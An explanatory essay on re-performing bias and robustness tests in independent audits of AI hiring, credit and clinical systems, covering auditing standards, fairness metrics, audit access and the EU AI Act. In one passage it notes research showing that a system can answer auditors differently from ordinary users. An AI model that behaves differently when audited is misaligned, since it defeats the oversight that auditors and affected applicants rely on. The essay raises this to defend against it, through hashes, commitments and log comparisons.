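# Re-performing Bias and Robustness Tests in Independent Audits of AI Decision Systems

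## Re-performance as audit evidence, and the tests it repeats

Developers of AI systems that screen job applicants, score loans or flag patients usually test those systems for bias and robustness. A bias test compares how the system treats different groups of people. A robustness test checks whether its decisions stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, such as the file format of a résumé. In re-performance, an independent auditor repeats these tests instead of relying on the developer's report of them. The technique and most of its vocabulary come from financial auditing.

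Eightfold AI sells software that scores how well each job applicant fits a position, from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. In February 2025 the company tested its model for bias on applications from 2023 and 2024. For each group of applicants, it computed the share scoring above the median and divided it by the highest share of any group. The lowest result was 0.907, for Asian women, which is above 0.8, the level below which US practice calls for scrutiny. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, so Eightfold submitted its figures to the auditing firm BABL AI, which passed the model on every section of the audit (*Summary of Bias Audit Results*, 2025).

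BABL AI had to decide how to check numbers that someone else had produced. Its lead auditor lists procedures such as inspecting documents and samples of the test data, interviewing employees, and observing parts of the analysis. The list is explicitly incomplete, but it does not include running the model. Whether procedures like these are enough depends on what each kind of evidence can support.

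### How auditors gather evidence

Two documents supply the usual definitions. PCAOB's *AS 1105* applies to audits of US public companies (the PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the firms that do them). Its international counterpart is ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 500* (2015), the Australian version, reproduces most of the ISA 500 text. The definitions in the two are nearly the same, and they carry over to an AI bias test easily enough:

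- Inquiry means seeking information from knowledgeable people. The auditor asks the vendor's engineers how they chose the cut-off score.
- Inspection means examining records or documents. The auditor reads the test report and opens part of the data file.
- Observation means watching other people carry out a procedure. The auditor sits beside the vendor's analyst while the analyst runs the test.
- Recalculation means checking the mathematical accuracy of information. The auditor divides one group's rate by another's and compares the answer with the report.
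- Re-performance means independently executing a procedure that company personnel originally performed. The auditor feeds the applications to the model and works out the rates from what comes back.

Both standards add confirmation from third parties and the analysis of plausible relationships in the data, which matter less here.

PCAOB's *AS 2201*, on auditing a company's internal controls, ranks four of these procedures by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance. The ranking reflects a general rule, found in both evidence standards, that evidence auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. The three weaker procedures leave the auditor depending on other people. An engineer may misremember, which is one reason PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as support for a conclusion that a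 control works. People may do a job differently when an auditor is watching, and observation doesn't show how they do it at other times. A document is only as reliable as the company's controls over producing it. Collecting more evidence from the same source does not help much, since ten documents from one unreliable process share its faults.

The AUASB warns that generalisations about reliability, such as this rule, have "important exceptions". Good evidence must also be relevant. An auditor who re-runs a bias test on last year's version of a model has direct, reliable evidence about that version, but not about the version being audited.

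Accounting rules were not written for AI tests, and the *AS 2201* ranking concerns controls over financial reporting, so it is fair to ask whether they should govern such tests. BABL AI notes that generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms do not yet exist, and cites *AS 1105* as a guide "where applicable". The analogy seems sound on the main point, since a vendor's bias test is a procedure that company staff performed and an outsider can repeat. IAASB (2026) released a proposed revision of the international standard, ISA 500, for public consultation in August 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2027 as the target for the final version.

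### Three depths of checking

An auditor can check an AI test by recalculating the reported figures from recorded outputs, re-running the system on the developer's data, or designing a new independent test. Each option needs more access than the one before, which the auditor may have to secure by contract or by law.

Recalculation takes the least work. With a file of scores and group labels, an auditor can recompute every rate and ratio. Some of this is possible from Eightfold's published tables alone. They give a scoring rate of 0.624 for women and 0.599 for men, and an impact ratio of 0.932 for men, but 0.599 divided by 0.624 is 0.960. Two digits were most likely swapped in the women's rate. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Eightfold staff, uses a sample from the same audit data and gives the women's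 rate as 64.2%, and 0.599 divided by 0.642 is 0.933, close to the published ratio. In the notes under the tables, BABL AI also reports 60.3 million applications with unknown race or ethnicity, but only 50.9 million with "at least" an unknown gender or an unknown race. The second count should include all 60.3 million, so it cannot be smaller. The 50.9 million figure would make sense as a count of applications missing both.

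Neither problem changes the verdict. However, the audit's criteria required evidence that the calculations were accurate, and readers can find both problems by checking the arithmetic in the published report.

Recalculation cannot show whether the vendor's file is complete or accurate. If the vendor dropped some rows, recorded outputs from an older model or attached the wrong group labels, the recalculated results will still match the reported ones.

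Re-performance closes part of that gap. The auditor runs the system on the developer's test data and computes the results afresh. This can reveal that the present system does not produce the recorded scores, that the description omits a preparation step, or that two runs on identical input disagree. Carrying out the method also exposes vagueness in the developer's description of it. BABL AI defines Eightfold's scoring rate as the proportion of a group scoring above the population's median. No more than half of any population can score strictly above its own median, yet every group in the tables has a rate between about 60% and 70%. Anzenberg and colleagues counted scores at or above the median. That would explain the high rates, because scores move in half-point steps and many applications fall exactly on the median. Taking the median over all applications, including the tens of millions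 with no declared gender or race, might also explain them. An auditor who has to write the code that applies the cut-off must find out which explanation is correct.

That benefit disappears if the auditor uses the vendor's script. A bug in the script will produce the same error again, and the auditor may mistake the matching results for confirmation.

Re-running the test also does not check the developer's choice of data. Eightfold's comparison of men and women uses 21.5 million applications and leaves out 53.2 million of unknown gender, about 71% of the combined total. If people who do not declare a gender fare differently, re-running the test on the others will not show it. AUASB makes the same point about payments, where a test for authorisation is less reliable if the population of payments is incomplete. Eightfold also tested the model with no specific calibration, although its customers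 can calibrate the job requirements, which may change the scores. An auditor who repeated the test exactly would therefore learn nothing about the results for customers who do calibrate.

For those questions, the auditor needs a new independent test, using data, cases or groupings that the auditor chose. It can include people missing from the developer's data, or split results that the developer averaged. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the hypothetical example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. If the results were averaged over all jobs, the two patterns would cancel out and the tool would look fair.

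A new test is a poor way to check the developer's own figure, though. If the auditor finds an impact ratio of 0.75 where the developer reported 0.93, the developer may have made a mistake, or the applicants in the two tests may differ. Only a re-run on the original data can separate those explanations. The PCAOB also does not let auditors project results to a whole population from items they picked for being suspicious or risk-prone. Fifty résumés written to provoke a failure can prove that the failure exists, but they cannot show how often it affects real applicants. The auditor's test may also be badly designed.

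These are complements, and an auditor with enough access would want all three. When they conflict, *AS 1105* requires the auditor to do the further work needed to resolve the matter. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control fails than that it works, and the same should hold for a bias test. One confirmed mismatch is enough to put a reported figure in doubt, but a match supports the figure only for the data and settings of that run.

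### The quantities these tests measure

Suppose a model screens the résumés of 200 men and 200 women, and half of each group is qualified. It selects 100 men, of whom 80 are qualified, and 76 women, of whom 62 are qualified. The auditor then converts all 400 résumés to another file format, runs the model again, and finds that 12 decisions have changed.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
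| Selection rate | Share of a group that receives the favourable decision | Men 100/200 = 0.50; women 76/200 = 0.38 |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group | 0.38/0.50 = 0.76 |
| Four-fifths rule | An impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny | 0.76 is below 0.8, so the women's result calls for scrutiny |
| Demographic-parity gap | Difference between the groups' selection rates | 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12 |
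| Equalized-odds gap | Larger of the differences in true-positive rate and false-positive rate | Larger of 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18 and 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06, so 0.18 |
| Flip rate | Share of cases whose decision changes between runs or after a specified change to the input | 12/400 = 0.03 |

The true-positive rate is the share of qualified people whom the model selects, and the false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. An auditor therefore needs a record of who was qualified to compute the equalized-odds gap. Selection rates are easier to obtain because they need no such record, but they cannot show whether the model overlooks qualified women or fewer of the women were qualified. The flip rate captures changes that the overall selection rate can miss. If six of the twelve changed decisions went from yes to no and the other six from no to yes, the overall selection rate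 would stay the same.

None of the measures in the table takes account of how many people the auditor tested. The two-sample z-test does. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the group sizes, and $p$ for the selection rate of both groups together, the statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ is 176/400 = 0.44, and $z$ is about 2.4. If the model selected both groups at the same underlying rate, values beyond 1.96 in either direction would arise less than 5% of the time, so most analysts would call the difference statistically significant. If each group had only 50 people and the rates stayed the same, with 25 men and 19 women selected, the impact ratio would still be 0.76, but $z$ would fall to 1.2, and chance could plausibly explain the difference.

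Very large samples reverse the problem. Eightfold's ratio for men is comfortably above 0.8, yet with more than 21 million applications the $z$ value exceeds 100, whichever figure for women is the right one. (That overstates the case somewhat. The formula assumes independent observations, and the counts are of applications, so one person can appear many times.)

The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, publishes the four-fifths rule in guidelines that date from 1978. Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths will "generally" count as evidence of adverse impact. But smaller differences may also count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers. An auditor who reports only whether the ratio cleared 0.8 has therefore applied only part of the rule.

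The guidelines may not last in their present form. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the federal regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the EEOC said in its summary that other agencies could continue to interpret and apply the guidelines. Rescinding them would not change how the impact ratio is calculated, but it could change the legal weight of the 0.8 threshold.

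Comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold is a weak test. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it produces false alarms in small groups and misses disparities in large ones, and proposes hypothesis tests that adapt to group size. For very small groups, an auditor may have to report that the data could not have revealed a disparity of the size in question. A more modest remedy is to print a sampling interval beside each ratio. On about 10,000 candidate-job pairs, Anzenberg and colleagues put the lowest race impact ratio for Eightfold's model at 0.957 ± 0.060, so the whole interval lies above the 0.8 threshold. For DeepSeek R1, a general-purpose language model they tested for comparison, the lowest ratio was 0.809 ± 0.040. That ratio passes, but its interval runs from 0.769 to 0.849, so the data do not settle whether the true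 ratio is above 0.8.

### Why bias and robustness tests go together

A sampling interval accounts for chance in which people were tested, but not for the possibility that the model would have decided differently about the same people on another day. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) draws on work by Sharma and colleagues to argue that an auditor cannot reliably judge an unstable model's fairness, because group differences may reflect the instability instead of systematic bias. Webster also describes an audit in which Rhea and colleagues found substantial instability in two commercial personality-prediction products, Humantic AI and Crystal, when they changed details irrelevant to the job, such as résumé file format.

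A robustness failure can create a disparity between groups. For example, if the software that reads résumés garbles one file format, and one group of applicants uses that format more often, that group's selection rate will drop for a reason unrelated to its members' experience. Converting the files will remove the drop. A bias test alone would record the disparity without identifying its cause.

Less obviously, instability can also hide a gap. If each decision about the 200 men and 200 women in the earlier example has a one-in-ten chance of being reversed in any given run, the reversals pull every selection rate towards one half. The men's average rate stays at 0.50, while the women's rises from 0.38 to 0.404 (0.38 × 0.9 + 0.62 × 0.1). The impact ratio calculated from those averages rises from 0.76 to 0.81, so the model now passes the 0.8 threshold even though its decisions have become worse.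 Because different decisions are reversed each time, a single run with groups of this size is about equally likely to land above or below 0.8. A flip rate would reveal the instability, since two such runs would disagree about roughly 18% of the applicants.

Rhea and colleagues distinguish between changes in a candidate's score across repeated tests and changes in the order of candidates. If every score rose by half a point, a fixed cut-off of 3 would let more people through, but a cut-off reset to the new median would select the same people as before. An auditor therefore has to know how the system turns scores into decisions before deciding which kind of change matters.

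In the extreme case of the noise argument, a model decides by tossing a coin, so every group has an expected selection rate of one half and the expected disparity is zero. A model that gives everyone nearly the same score can also show little or no disparity without any randomness, and a flip rate would not expose it because its decisions may be perfectly stable. Webster found a similar problem among eight AI platforms used to screen résumés, where several that appeared relatively unbiased could not tell relevant from irrelevant experience for the role. To detect this, the auditor has to include applicants who plainly do not fit the job and check whether the model scores them lower.

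## Getting access to the system and confirming it is the one in use

To repeat Eightfold's test, an auditor would need the applications, a group label for each applicant and a way to run the model. The published tables include none of these. An auditor has to ask for different things depending on the purpose of the check.

| Purpose | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Recalculation | Recorded outputs, a group label for each case, the thresholds, and the definition of each reported figure |
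| Re-performance | All of the above, plus the developer's test inputs, the preprocessing code and query access to the system |
| New independent test | Query access for cases of the auditor's choosing, group labels for those cases, and the thresholds that customers use |
| Explaining a result | Model weights, training data and records of how the developer trained the model |

Query access, or black-box access, lets an auditor submit cases and see the results, but not how the system reaches them. Preprocessing code prepares raw input for the model, for example by extracting years of experience from a résumé. The weights are numbers, set during training, that the model uses to turn an input into a score.

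Access agreements also have to define "the system". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a hiring tool that sorts applicants into job categories, scores each category with its own algorithm, and compares the scores with a threshold. An auditor who can query only one of the scoring algorithms will not notice applicants whom the tool sorted into the wrong category. If the developer tested only that algorithm, the auditor needs access both to the algorithm, to reproduce the developer's figure, and to the point where real applications enter the tool, to check whether the figure holds for the whole tool.

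### Query access as the minimum

Cen and Alur compare four things a developer could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model. The same training data can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, because the outcome also depends on design choices and the random values from which training starts. The training procedure and the bare structure have the same weakness, so an auditor can learn how this particular system behaves only from the trained model. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query it.

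Testing a system through queries also has practical advantages. It reveals little about the developer's technology, and an auditor can reuse the same test after a redesign, as long as the inputs and outputs keep their form. The auditor can also try cases that have not yet arisen, much as a crash test shows what a car would do in an accident.

The argument for relying on queries is strong for bias figures, because selection rates are calculated from a system's outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained neural networks to estimate each classifier's demographic-parity gap from between 4 and 100 queries. For all but the smallest estimating networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internal values cut it by only 0.01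 to 0.03.

These were toy models with five inputs each, but ordinary statistics support the same conclusion. When selection rates are near one half, the standard error of the gap between two groups' rates (its typical chance error) is about 0.10 with 50 people in each group and about 0.01 with 5,000, whether or not the auditor has seen the weights. An auditor negotiating access for a bias test should therefore worry more about a cap on the number of queries than about seeing the weights. The auditor also has to get group labels and a record of who was qualified from another source, because queries do not supply them.

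### The case for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only query a system miss too much, because it can receive so many possible inputs that they test only the ones they think of. An auditor who has the weights can calculate gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and use them to search for inputs that make the system fail. This matters most for robustness, because a gradient search looks for the worst case, while converting résumés to five file formats shows only how the system handles those five.

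Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, source code, training data and the results of the developer's internal tests. This access can help an auditor trace a disparity to its cause, such as training examples labelled by an unrepresentative group of people. The internal test results are also valuable because an auditor who sees only the submitted report cannot know whether the developer ran the bias test once or ran it five ways and reported the best result.

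Cen and Alur accept much of this. They say that auditors cannot learn from queries what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice. They give the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes and so amplified emotional content. An early look at the training objective might have led the company to reconsider. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, and the right level of access depends on the claim under audit. When Goyal and colleagues turned from measuring fairness gaps to detecting altered answers, access to the model's internals became the most useful resource.

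### Trade secrets, privacy and secure environments

Outside auditors usually get less access than they ask for. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that external researchers often have only query access, while internal teams may have full access, and that competition is making companies more restrictive. Some vendors agree to give outsiders more access, as the hiring vendor pymetrics did for outside researchers.

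Developers object mainly that access would expose trade secrets and personal data. Even query access carries some of this risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used it to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data or train a copy. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim seems about right for measuring a selection rate, but it does not hold for finding the cause of a disparity.

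There are several practical answers:

- **A secure room at the developer's premises.** The auditor works with the model there and cannot take it away. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes "clean rooms" with no external network access or data export for the auditors who handle the most sensitive material, while others see only governance records.
- **A research interface.** Casper and colleagues describe one in which auditors write their tests on mock versions of the model and data. The developer then runs the tests on the real ones.
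- **Secure enclaves.** These are protected areas of a processor that shield the data and software inside them from the rest of the machine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in production.
- **Legal terms.** Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules, and Casper and colleagues suggest that similar terms could bring the risk of leaks close to the risk that employees pose.

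A hosted environment protects the developer, but it also means the audit runs on computers the developer controls. The auditor should bring independently written test code, record every query and response, and agree beforehand on what can be exported. If nothing could be exported, the auditor would have nothing to report. Allowing the export of counts and rates, but not individual records or model weights, addresses most of the objection to exports. The developer should be able to block the release of secrets, but should not be able to block results because they are unfavorable.

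### What Annex VII of the EU AI Act provides

Access by agreement depends on the developer's goodwill. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* contrasts AI with finance, where regulated auditors have a legal right to information. Cen and Alur note that New York City's audit law does not specify how auditors are to be given access. The EU AI Act requires developers, whom it calls providers, to put every "high-risk" system through a conformity assessment before selling it or putting it into use. In some cases, the assessment is carried out by a notified body, an independent organisation designated for the purpose.

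The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives the wording of the main external procedure, which runs as follows:

1. The provider chooses a notified body and submits the system's technical documentation (points 4.1 and 4.2).
2. The notified body examines the documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as its tasks require, it gets "full access" to the training, validation and testing data sets, if appropriate by remote connection (4.3).
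3. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must "itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate" (4.4).
4. It can obtain access to the model, including the relevant parameters, only as a last resort. Access must be necessary, all other reasonable means must have proved insufficient, and the notified body must give reasons for its request. Laws on intellectual property and trade secrets still apply (4.5).
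5. If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate (4.6).
6. Afterwards the notified body audits the provider's quality management system periodically, and may run additional tests on certified systems during those audits (5.3).

Re-performance is therefore a fallback, since a notified body does not have to run the system if it finds the provider's test reports satisfactory. If it does test, the annex does not specify whether it should repeat the provider's tests or design its own.

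The annex also puts access to training data near the beginning and access to the model at the end, nearly the reverse of the order Cen and Alur recommend. Point 4.5 presumably does not rule out ordinary queries, since a notified body could hardly carry out the tests in point 4.4 without running the system. But the annex does not mention query access, so the notified body would be wise to put it in the contract.

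### Which systems go through it, and when

Most systems in this field do not go through Annex VII. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains who assesses which systems, and the table adds the current dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | A notified body under Annex VII, or the provider itself if it has fully applied official standards | 2 December 2027 |
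| The other uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider itself, with no notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices and other products under listed EU safety laws | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A vendor of hiring or credit-scoring software assesses its own product. An outside auditor of such software cannot invoke Annex VII and has to obtain equivalent access by contract, though the Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to these uses. For biometrics, the provider can choose between self-assessment and a notified body only where official standards or substitute specifications exist. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body.

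Software that flags patients will often count as a medical device. Its assessment then follows medical-device law, but the AI Act's Annex VII rules on data access, further tests and model access also apply. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds the rules on periodic audits. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, question in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* whether procedures written for other products suit the risks of AI.

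The dates in the table come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk obligations were due to begin. It postponed the obligations by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The European Union justified the delay by citing late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national assessment systems. Team-NB, an association of medical-device notified bodies, had warned in May 2026 that designation under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. The regulation lets qualifying product-law bodies assess AI systems in the meantime if they apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

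The high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market before the new dates until their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The regulation also affects access to group labels. It lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect bias, provided that no other party accesses the data and that the developer deletes it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Annex VII gives notified bodies full access to testing data, but neither provision refers to the other. An auditor may find that the developer has deleted the labels or believes it may not show them. One possible solution is to run the auditor's code on the labelled data inside the developer's systems and release only the totals, though lawyers might disagree over whether that counts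 as access. Sex and age are not among the EU's special categories of data, so tests on those groups do not face this obstacle.

### Checking that the tested system is the deployed one

Cen and Alur treat the results of black-box tests as faithful to how a system behaves in practice. That can hold only if the auditor queried the system that makes the real decisions. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues discuss research showing that a system can give auditors different answers than it gives ordinary users. The mismatch may more often be innocent, as when a developer prepares a copy for the audit and then updates the live system, or a customer changes a threshold.

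The AI Act partly addresses whether the system tested is the one in use. A certificate under Annex VII must contain the data needed to identify the system, and the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial. The system in use can therefore lawfully come to differ from the one the notified body tested.

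An auditor would naturally start with the system's version records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists documentation, data traceability and access to logs among the conditions for outside scrutiny. The auditor needs the version of every part that can change a decision, including the preprocessing code, the thresholds and, for a language model, the standing instructions it receives with each case. Deployment records should show when each version went live and for which customers. But the developer writes these records, and a model can change while its version name stays the same. A later section covers this problem.

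**File hashes** are harder to get wrong. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single character in the file changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same string. The auditor computes the hash of each file in the tested system, then watches an engineer do the same on the live servers. If the strings match, the files are identical.

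A hash comparison covers only the files that the auditor hashes, and two systems with the same weights can make different decisions if their thresholds differ. A match also does not show that the company uses those files to decide real applications, since it may run several versions side by side. A mismatch is ambiguous too, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash but not necessarily the decisions. If the vendor rents a language model from another company, the vendor has no weights file to hash.

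The auditor can use production logs to test directly whether the system being audited behaves like the live one. The auditor draws a random sample of past decisions from the live system, runs the original inputs through the tested system and compares the results. If all decisions in a sample of 300 match, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of decisions in the log would differ. The sample can still miss a small customer with its own settings. If that customer accounts for 0.5% of decisions, a sample of 300 has about a 22% chance of containing none of them, so the auditor should sample each major configuration separately.

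The log must hold the raw inputs as they were at the time of each decision, because applicants may have edited their profiles since. To allow for instability, the auditor should first run the tested system twice on the same inputs and measure how often its decisions change, then check whether they differ from the log more often than that. Where possible, the auditor should get the logged decisions from customers instead of the vendor, for example from an employer's own record of the scores it received, because the vendor does not control that record.

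**Observed deployment** means watching the developer install the tested version on the live servers and direct real cases to it. This can confirm what hashes cannot, but only while the auditor is watching. An auditor can also return unannounced, or submit a few test cases through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those from the audit. The customer should know about the test cases so that recruiters don't spend time on fictitious applicants.

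**Cryptographic commitments** let a developer bind itself to one version without revealing it. The developer combines the model file $m$ with a random number $r$, applies a hash function $H$ and publishes the result:

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

The two bars mean that the developer joins $m$ and $r$ into a single file. Outsiders cannot work back from $c$ to the model, and the developer cannot later find a different model that produces the same $c$. Without the random number, anyone could discover a small secret, such as a committed threshold, by hashing every plausible value. During the audit, the developer gives $m$ and $r$ to the auditor, in a secure room if necessary, and the auditor confirms that they produce $c$ before testing the model.

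This links the test to the published value, but not to live decisions. To make that link, the developer could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each decision, which would let anyone verify, without seeing the model, that the committed model produced the decision. Creating such a proof takes far more computation than making the decision. A secure enclave requires less computation. It can sign a hash of the software it has loaded, and the auditor can compare that hash with the one from the audit, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's maker.

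## Re-running a bias test step by step

Once an auditor can run the system and has confirmed that it is the live one, repeating a bias test is mostly careful record-keeping. The order of the work matters because an auditor who has already seen the results can easily make choices that favour the answer they want.

In this hypothetical example, a vendor's software scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a customer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. The vendor reports that in 2025 the software selected 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 126 of 300 in group B. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.42, so the impact ratio is 0.84, which the vendor calls a pass.

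### The claim and the criterion

The auditor starts by writing the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false, such as "Among all the people who applied to this customer in 2025, the software selected group B at no less than 0.8 times the rate of group A." "The software passed its bias test" is too vague. If the vendor's report leaves out the population, the period or the measure, the auditor should get the missing detail in writing before testing. Otherwise the vendor can answer a bad result by saying it meant something narrower.

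The pass mark also needs a source, and New York City's Local Law 144 does not provide one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit results. The 0.8 threshold comes from the EEOC guidelines, whose standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. A contract can still adopt 0.8 as the pass mark. The auditor records who adopted it and whether a ratio of exactly 0.80 passes.

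It also helps to decide what the auditor's conclusion will cover. Brown (2026), in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, distinguishes attestation engagements, where the auditor verifies results the client has reported, from direct engagements, where the auditor measures the system. (Brown runs BABL AI, the firm that audited Eightfold.) Auditors can re-perform tests in both types. In an attestation, the conclusion concerns the client's reported figure, so a wrong figure is a finding even if the system is fair.

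### A plan before the results

Next the auditor writes a plan, dates it, and gives both sides a copy. The auditor already knows the vendor's 0.84, so the plan cannot be blind, but it can come before anyone on the audit team opens the records. It should settle at least these points:

- which records count, and how the auditor will treat duplicates, withdrawals and applicants without a score
- where the group labels come from, and what happens to people who have none
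- the measure, the criterion and the smallest group that the auditor will test
- the number of runs, and the size of difference that counts as a mismatch
- the order in which the auditor will look for causes if there is one

In the example, the verdict depends on how the auditor treats missing scores. Choosing the rule after seeing both results would be hard to defend.

Sticking to an audit plan can leave the largest gaps untested. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an audit procedure for clinical risk models and tried it on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. Their plan included significance tests for 15 single characteristics, such as income or race, but none for combinations. The largest equalized-odds gaps appeared in combinations, with race and insurance together averaging 0.70. The authors reported those gaps but did not claim them as findings. They were right not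 to, but the untested gaps are a good reason to consider combinations early.

The plan should also include the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect. For a difference between two selection rates, a common approximation is

$$\text{smallest detectable gap} \approx 2.8\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for significance at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With 600 people in group A, about 300 in group B and $p$ near one half, the answer is about 0.10. Group A's rate is 0.50, so an impact ratio of 0.8 also corresponds to a gap of 0.10, and the test is only just large enough.

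An auditor who skips this calculation can mistake a weak test for evidence of no bias. For age, Roy and colleagues found an average gap of 0.11 and no significant result for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had too few patients with the disease for the test to reliably detect gaps below about 0.33, so the data could not show whether the model treated age groups alike.

### Reconciling the test records with the source population

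The auditor should start from the customer's own record of who applied, not from the vendor's test file, which holds 900 applicants. The customer's record for 2025 lists 1,000 applications. Of these, 45 are duplicates and 25 came from people who withdrew before the software processed them. That leaves 930 people, so the vendor's file is 30 short.

The auditor matches the two lists person by person, using application numbers, because the totals can agree even when the lists differ. A file that lacked 30 people and repeated 30 others would have the right number of rows. The auditor should check in both directions, since the vendor's file may also contain people who never applied to this customer.

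All 30 missing people belonged to group B. They had uploaded scanned résumés that the software could not read, so it gave them no score. The customer's system rejected anyone without a score of at least 60, including these 30 people. When the vendor later ran its bias test, its script deleted every row with a blank score.

An auditor could not have found this from the vendor's file alone, because recalculating the ratio from it and re-running its 900 applications would both give 0.84. Adding back just sixteen missing rejections in group B would push the ratio below 0.8.

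Auditors do not always receive the customer's list. New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, which sets out what an audit under Local Law 144 must contain, includes an example in which the vendor supplies data it collected from several employers. An auditor in that position should ask at least some of the employers for their own records.

The figures in that example also show why an auditor should check tables against each other. One table lists 408 Hispanic applicants and 204 selections, a rate of 50%. Another splits each racial group by sex, and its Hispanic men and women total 395 applicants and 172 selections, a rate of 44%. The counts for every other group agree. Thirteen extra applicants cannot account for 32 extra selections, so at least one table must be wrong. The impact ratio for Hispanic applicants is 0.97 on the first set of counts and 0.84 on the second. An auditor can find the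 discrepancy by adding up two columns. The numbers are only illustrative, but they have been in an official rule since 2023.

The auditor also has to decide at this stage how to treat small groups. New York City lets the auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In the city's example, the only impact ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American women, who are 17 of the 2,571 applicants. The auditor could omit that ratio, and there is a case for doing so, since one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor would still have to justify the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, from which readers can calculate the ratio.

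Finally, the auditor checks whether the vendor narrowed the population on purpose. DCWP allows an audit to cover only some regions or periods, but says the audit should explain why. Brown says that limits by industry or job level also need a justification. The decision whether to pool different positions needs one too, and it can change the result a good deal.

### Attaching group labels

The best group labels are self-reported. The auditor joins them to the application records by application number and checks a sample by hand, because a join that is off by one row assigns each applicant another person's group and still produces a plausible ratio.

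New York City requires the auditor to state how many people did not declare a group. The auditor can also calculate how much those people could change the result. In the example everyone declared a group, but suppose another 40 applicants had not, and the software had selected 16 of them. If the 16 all belonged to group B and the 24 rejected applicants to group A, the correct ratio for all 970 people would be 0.85. If the groups were reversed, it would be 0.69. Missing only 4% of the labels is therefore enough to leave the verdict uncertain. The true ratio probably lies well inside these extremes, but calculating them requires no assumptions about who doesn't declare a group. With 71% of the labels missing, as for gender in Eightfold's data, the range would be too wide to be useful.

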